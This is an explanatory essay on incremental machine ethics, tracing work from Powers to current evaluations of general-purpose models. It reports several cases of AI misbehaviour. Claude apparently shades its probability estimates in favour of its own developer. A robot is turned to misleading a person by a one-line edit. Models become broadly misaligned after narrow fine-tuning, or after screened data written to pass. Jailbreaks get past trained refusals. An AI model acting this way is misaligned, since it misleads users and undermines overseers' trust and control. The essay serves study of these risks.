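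Philosophers who follow John Searle would answer that the computer only manipulates symbols, whose meaning comes from its programmers. Powers replies that he can think of no evidence that could show that a computer's internal states mean nothing to it. People cannot inspect one another's reasons either, so they rely on what others say and do. A brain scan would not reveal a person's reasons, because reasons belong to a different level of explanation from blood flow and neurons. He also compares programmers to parents, who give a child its genes and much of its instruction without preventing it from having its own reasons.

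The comparison with humans weakens one argument against computers but provides little evidence for them. People have some basis for attributing reasons to each other that they lack with a machine, because each of them has reasons and the others have similar bodies and histories. Powers also argues that intentional states do not require consciousness, since a book can contain them without being conscious. But by his own distinction, the sentences in a book are external states, so the example leaves open whether something unconscious could have internal ones.

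These questions are close to those that the 2011 approach was meant to avoid. In his 2013 account, Powers still sets aside intelligence and consciousness, and he adds that a computer could be a moral agent without being a moral patient, so people would not automatically owe it anything. But he returns to a question about autonomy, asking whether the machine acts for its own reasons or merely carries out those of its programmers. In his earlier work on Kant, he asked only for a simulacrum of ethical deliberation, but in 2013 he rejects the idea that simulating human moral abilities is enough for agency.

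Engineers can still write constraints without deciding whether a robot has reasons. They can limit its speed, or let it report that someone has fallen but not what someone has said. Whether it has reasons matters again when they decide which jobs to give it. Powers fears "a hard lesson" if people deploy a computer in a critical setting before it has developed moral agency. An employer can test whether a robot handles emergencies well, but has no comparable test for whether the states behind its behaviour are its own.

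Powers connects the two issues by claiming that computers must have their own intentional states to behave in ways functionally equivalent to humans. If he is right, adapting constraints cannot achieve that equivalence unless the machine also develops such states. The claim seems too strong for narrow tasks, since a fall detector might notice falls as reliably as a nurse does even if its states mean nothing to it. It is more plausible for tasks that require a machine to recognise kinds of harm its programmers never described.

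## Later machines and the incremental approach, 2014–2026

An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up beetles and spiders along with crumbs. In 2014 Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics at a business school in Switzerland, began designing one that would spare beneficial insects. Bendel (2017) explains in *LADYBIRD* that the robot first needs to recognise a ladybird. A colour sensor looks for red or yellow, a second program measures the spots on the wings, and image recognition then checks the whole object, because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots.

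The robot's decisions follow a tree of questions. While vacuuming, it checks whether something is in its path. If the object is an animal, the robot checks its size. A cat is too big for the suction to harm, but the robot stops for a ladybird and, if necessary, informs anyone at home. Bendel attaches numbered notes to the branches giving the reasons for each, which may be moral, economic or about safe operation, so anyone who disagrees with a decision can see which assumption to change.

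Bendel calls the moral assumptions "crude and simple". He suggests that an owner who wants the spiders gone could have a version that still sucks them up, but admits that this contradicts the idea of an animal-friendly machine.

This design is close to Powers's approach, though Bendel does not cite him. Recognising a ladybird is a morally relevant ability, and stopping is the matching constraint. Bendel also considers giving the robot a separate container to collect ladybirds for the owner to release outdoors. The robot would no longer have to stop, but it could injure the insects while collecting them, and its engineers would need a new constraint for that.

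Bendel argues that the owner's morality is often enough for a machine in a house or garden, in answer to critics who often claim that moral machines need a global ethics and must therefore fail. This is plausible for a vacuum cleaner because few people mind how their neighbours treat beetles. Anyone who regards insects as moral patients will mind, however, and Bendel says that sorting living things by size and appearance would be much more problematic with humans. In 2017 the vacuum cleaner was still a design that his students were supposed to build, so the paper has no results on how well it works.

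### An experiment with ethical robots

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested their machines by putting two small humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons, only one of which was correct. One robot stood in for a person who did not know which button to press, and the other, the assistant, had the answer.

About once a second, an additional part of the assistant's controller, called an Ethical Layer, listed five possible actions: go to either button, point to either button, or do nothing. It predicted where each action would leave the two robots and scored the outcomes by how well the "person" did. The assistant waved its arms and pointed to the correct button when the person headed for the wrong one, but did not interfere when the person was already going the right way.

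Vanderelst and Winfield then changed how the program scored outcomes by editing a single line. One version of the assistant competed for the reward, and another misled the person into losing.

An incremental engineer would want something like the Ethical Layer, because programmers can inspect and revise it without rebuilding the rest of the robot. But they can just as easily reverse its purpose. The assistant could help the person only because it could predict where she was going and what she stood to lose, and those abilities also let it harm her. Engineers who add an ability so that a robot can follow a constraint may therefore need another constraint on that ability.

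The experiment was very simple, and the stand-in for the person always followed the assistant's advice, which real people would not do. It still shows that such a change is possible and easy. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering cannot prevent people from misusing robots and that legislation must. Powers's approach has the same limit, because well-meaning engineers can use it to add constraints, but it cannot stop anyone else from removing them.

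Powers continued to work on programmed principles. In his curriculum vitae, Powers (2023) lists a 2015 talk called "Top-down Machine Ethics", followed by the 2016 talk with Ganascia on nonmonotonic machine ethics. He also co-wrote two 2021 papers on autonomous vehicles, one of which used crash data to model ethical algorithms, and in 2022 gave a talk in Rome called "Can AIs Behave Themselves?". None of his later titles contains the word "incremental", so if he developed the 2011 approach further, he did so under another name.

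### Learning moral judgments from examples

Other researchers trained large neural networks to make moral judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Its developers did not have to write an exception for rescuing children, the kind of work that had held up Powers's Kantian project.

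Delphi gave the correct judgment on 92.8% of examples it had not seen before, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, one of the best general language models of the period. "Correct" meant only that an answer agreed with the judgments people had given. The comparison favoured Delphi because its training and test examples came from the same collection, and the researchers had not trained GPT-3 on that collection.

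Delphi handled far more situations than the Andersons' medical-ethics program, but nobody could inspect it to find its rule about bears. Programmers who disliked an answer could train it on more examples, but they would then have to check whether its other answers had changed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi was biased and inconsistent. They presented it as the bottom-up half of a method from Rawls, who also wanted principles that could overrule common opinion.

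In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson worried about systems that arise "in a black-box fashion from non-vetted data". He found it hard to see how anyone could ever guarantee that they would behave ethically, and thought people were unlikely to accept them without a guarantee. Nobody has produced such a guarantee, but companies have released these systems to the public.

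In the same discussion, Susan Leigh Anderson expected that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous machines would work in particular domains, each with a limited number of ethically relevant features. The incremental approach also works best in such domains, because an engineer can think through what a vacuum cleaner might do to an insect, but not everything a general-purpose machine might do.

### Abilities found by testing

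A general-purpose model is an AI system trained on broad data that can do many kinds of tasks, most of which nobody programmed individually. The engineers of a care robot decide to give it fall detection and know when they have done so, but the developers of a general-purpose model often have to test it after training to find out what it can do.

Hacking is a good example. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the range with a security firm, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier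 ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), this was because the range was meant to test whether a model could discover a way in by itself.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

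The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the simulated network. A real company might have noticed and stopped the attack.

Even so, the change since April was large. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which required a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The AI Security Institute estimated that the attack would take humans 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The ranges differ and the models come from different companies, so these figures do not measure any one model's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure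 on Zero Energy is a better comparison, because all three OpenAI models faced the same network. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

An engineer building a care robot can finish a constraint before switching on the ability that needs it. But a general-purpose model already has its abilities when training ends, so its developers have to find the dangerous ones and limit them before release. According to Constantin, the institute tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model later that month and rated it "Critical" for cyber capability at launch, a rating that the institute's results support.

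A model that fails a test might succeed with better tools or more time, and abilities can combine in ways that nobody tested. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

Harmful behaviour can also go unnoticed if nobody thinks to look for it. In an interview with Qureshi, the AI researcher Owain Evans described asking Claude for the probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, its developer, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A rule requiring honest estimates would cover this case, but the developers would have to compare answers for different companies to discover the violation.

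### Limits that come from training

When developers find a dangerous ability, they can train the model not to use it for certain purposes. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests for disallowed help with hacking. It tested this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also trained the model to apply stricter limits to users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, much as Madl and Franklin recommended rerunning a robot's old tests after each change.

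Of all current practices, this is probably the closest to Powers's definition. The models became better at hacking, and the company tightened their constraints in response. But a programmed speed limit applies every time a robot moves, whereas a trained refusal sometimes fails. Suppose each jailbreak attempt had an independent 91.5% chance of being refused. The probability that the model would refuse ten attempts in a row would be

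0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41,

so someone who tried ten times would probably succeed at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts for misuse, so this is only a rough illustration. It does explain why the company needs other safeguards around the model.

Trained limits also interact differently from programmed ones. When a programmer edits one rule in a robot's code, the other rules stay as they were, even if they now conflict with it. A neural network's behaviour instead depends on many numbers called weights, and training it for one purpose changes weights that also affect other behaviour.

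*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, training them further on a small, specialised set of examples of insecure computer code. The models then behaved badly on tests unrelated to code, while models trained on matched control data did not. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later work found that even training on aesthetic preferences can cause it.

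Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before the discovery became public had not expected it. They produced the effect with new sets of narrowly harmful examples and in models with 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead of 32 billion. Changing a very small add-on to the model was enough to produce it. The effect is therefore not limited to insecure code or large models, although *An Emergent Mirage* questions how robust it is.

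Developers screen training data for harmful content, but Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that data can pass such a screen and still make a small research model misaligned. This was a stress test in which they instructed Claude to write the data and gave it many attempts to pass the screen, so it does not show how often such data appears in normal training.

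For a care robot, engineers have to check each new constraint only against the older ones that might apply at the same time. They cannot limit the check this way with a trained model, because training might change seemingly unrelated behaviour. A developer who trains a model to be more useful to programmers may have to retest whether it still gives safe medical advice.

Some of these side effects may be good. Evans suggested to Qureshi that narrow training in good behaviour might also spread, an effect he called "emergent alignment". Developers also appear able to correct particular faults without much damage elsewhere. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the problems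 and largely preserved the models' general capability.

This is encouraging for an incremental approach, which works only if developers can fix one thing at a time. However, Anthropic notes that the researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Developers give models new abilities by training them further, and if that training weakens old constraints, developers will have to restore them each time as well as add new ones.

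### Capability thresholds

Some AI companies have safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they should have stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

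Like Powers, the companies start from what a machine can do and take precautions without first settling on a moral theory. That similarity alone is not evidence that they got the idea from him. Powers's definition concerns adapting constraints to new abilities in computers, but Anthropic's decision went further by responding to abilities it expected. Acting early gives a company more time to prepare, but outsiders cannot test an expectation the way the AI Security Institute tested Astra.

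Powers's constraints apply to what the machine itself does, whereas a company can also respond to a dangerous ability by restricting or monitoring the people who use the model, which is not machine ethics in the Andersons' sense. A threshold also divides abilities into those below and those above it, but under Powers's approach engineers would respond to every morally relevant ability, including minor ones such as a care robot's ability to recognise visitors. A policy about research speed does not affect whether a model keeps a patient's information confidential.

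Thresholds also leave the company to judge its own progress. Anthropic itself decided that it had met this threshold, and a company in that position may lose money if it concludes that it should slow down. Powers warned in 2013 that arguments from cost and efficiency can lead people to deploy computers too early, and his warning applies to such decisions too.

### Written codes that rank constraints

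Thresholds do not determine what a model should do when two of its constraints conflict. A company could write a code of conduct that ranks them. If a code ranked human control above finishing a task, for example, a model following it would have to let people shut it down at any time and give up on any task it could not complete within the rules.

Like any strict order of priority, this code would sometimes lead to a bad result. If a confused caregiver ordered the care robot to shut down while Maria was lying on the floor, a robot following the code would have to obey before it had called for help. A company could reasonably accept that risk, because people cannot rely on being able to stop a robot that may ignore a shutdown order whenever it thinks it has a good enough reason, and the robot's judgment might be wrong.

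Such a code starts with general priorities that apply whatever a model can do, whereas Powers's approach starts with specific constraints for particular abilities. A company could combine the two by keeping human control as the top priority and adapting the more detailed rules beneath it.

Writing a rule into a code does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Engineers can program a robot's off switch to cut the power whatever the rest of the software is doing. But if they rely on training to make a model accept shutdown, they have to test whether it still does so in the middle of a long task, and again after they train it to do something new.
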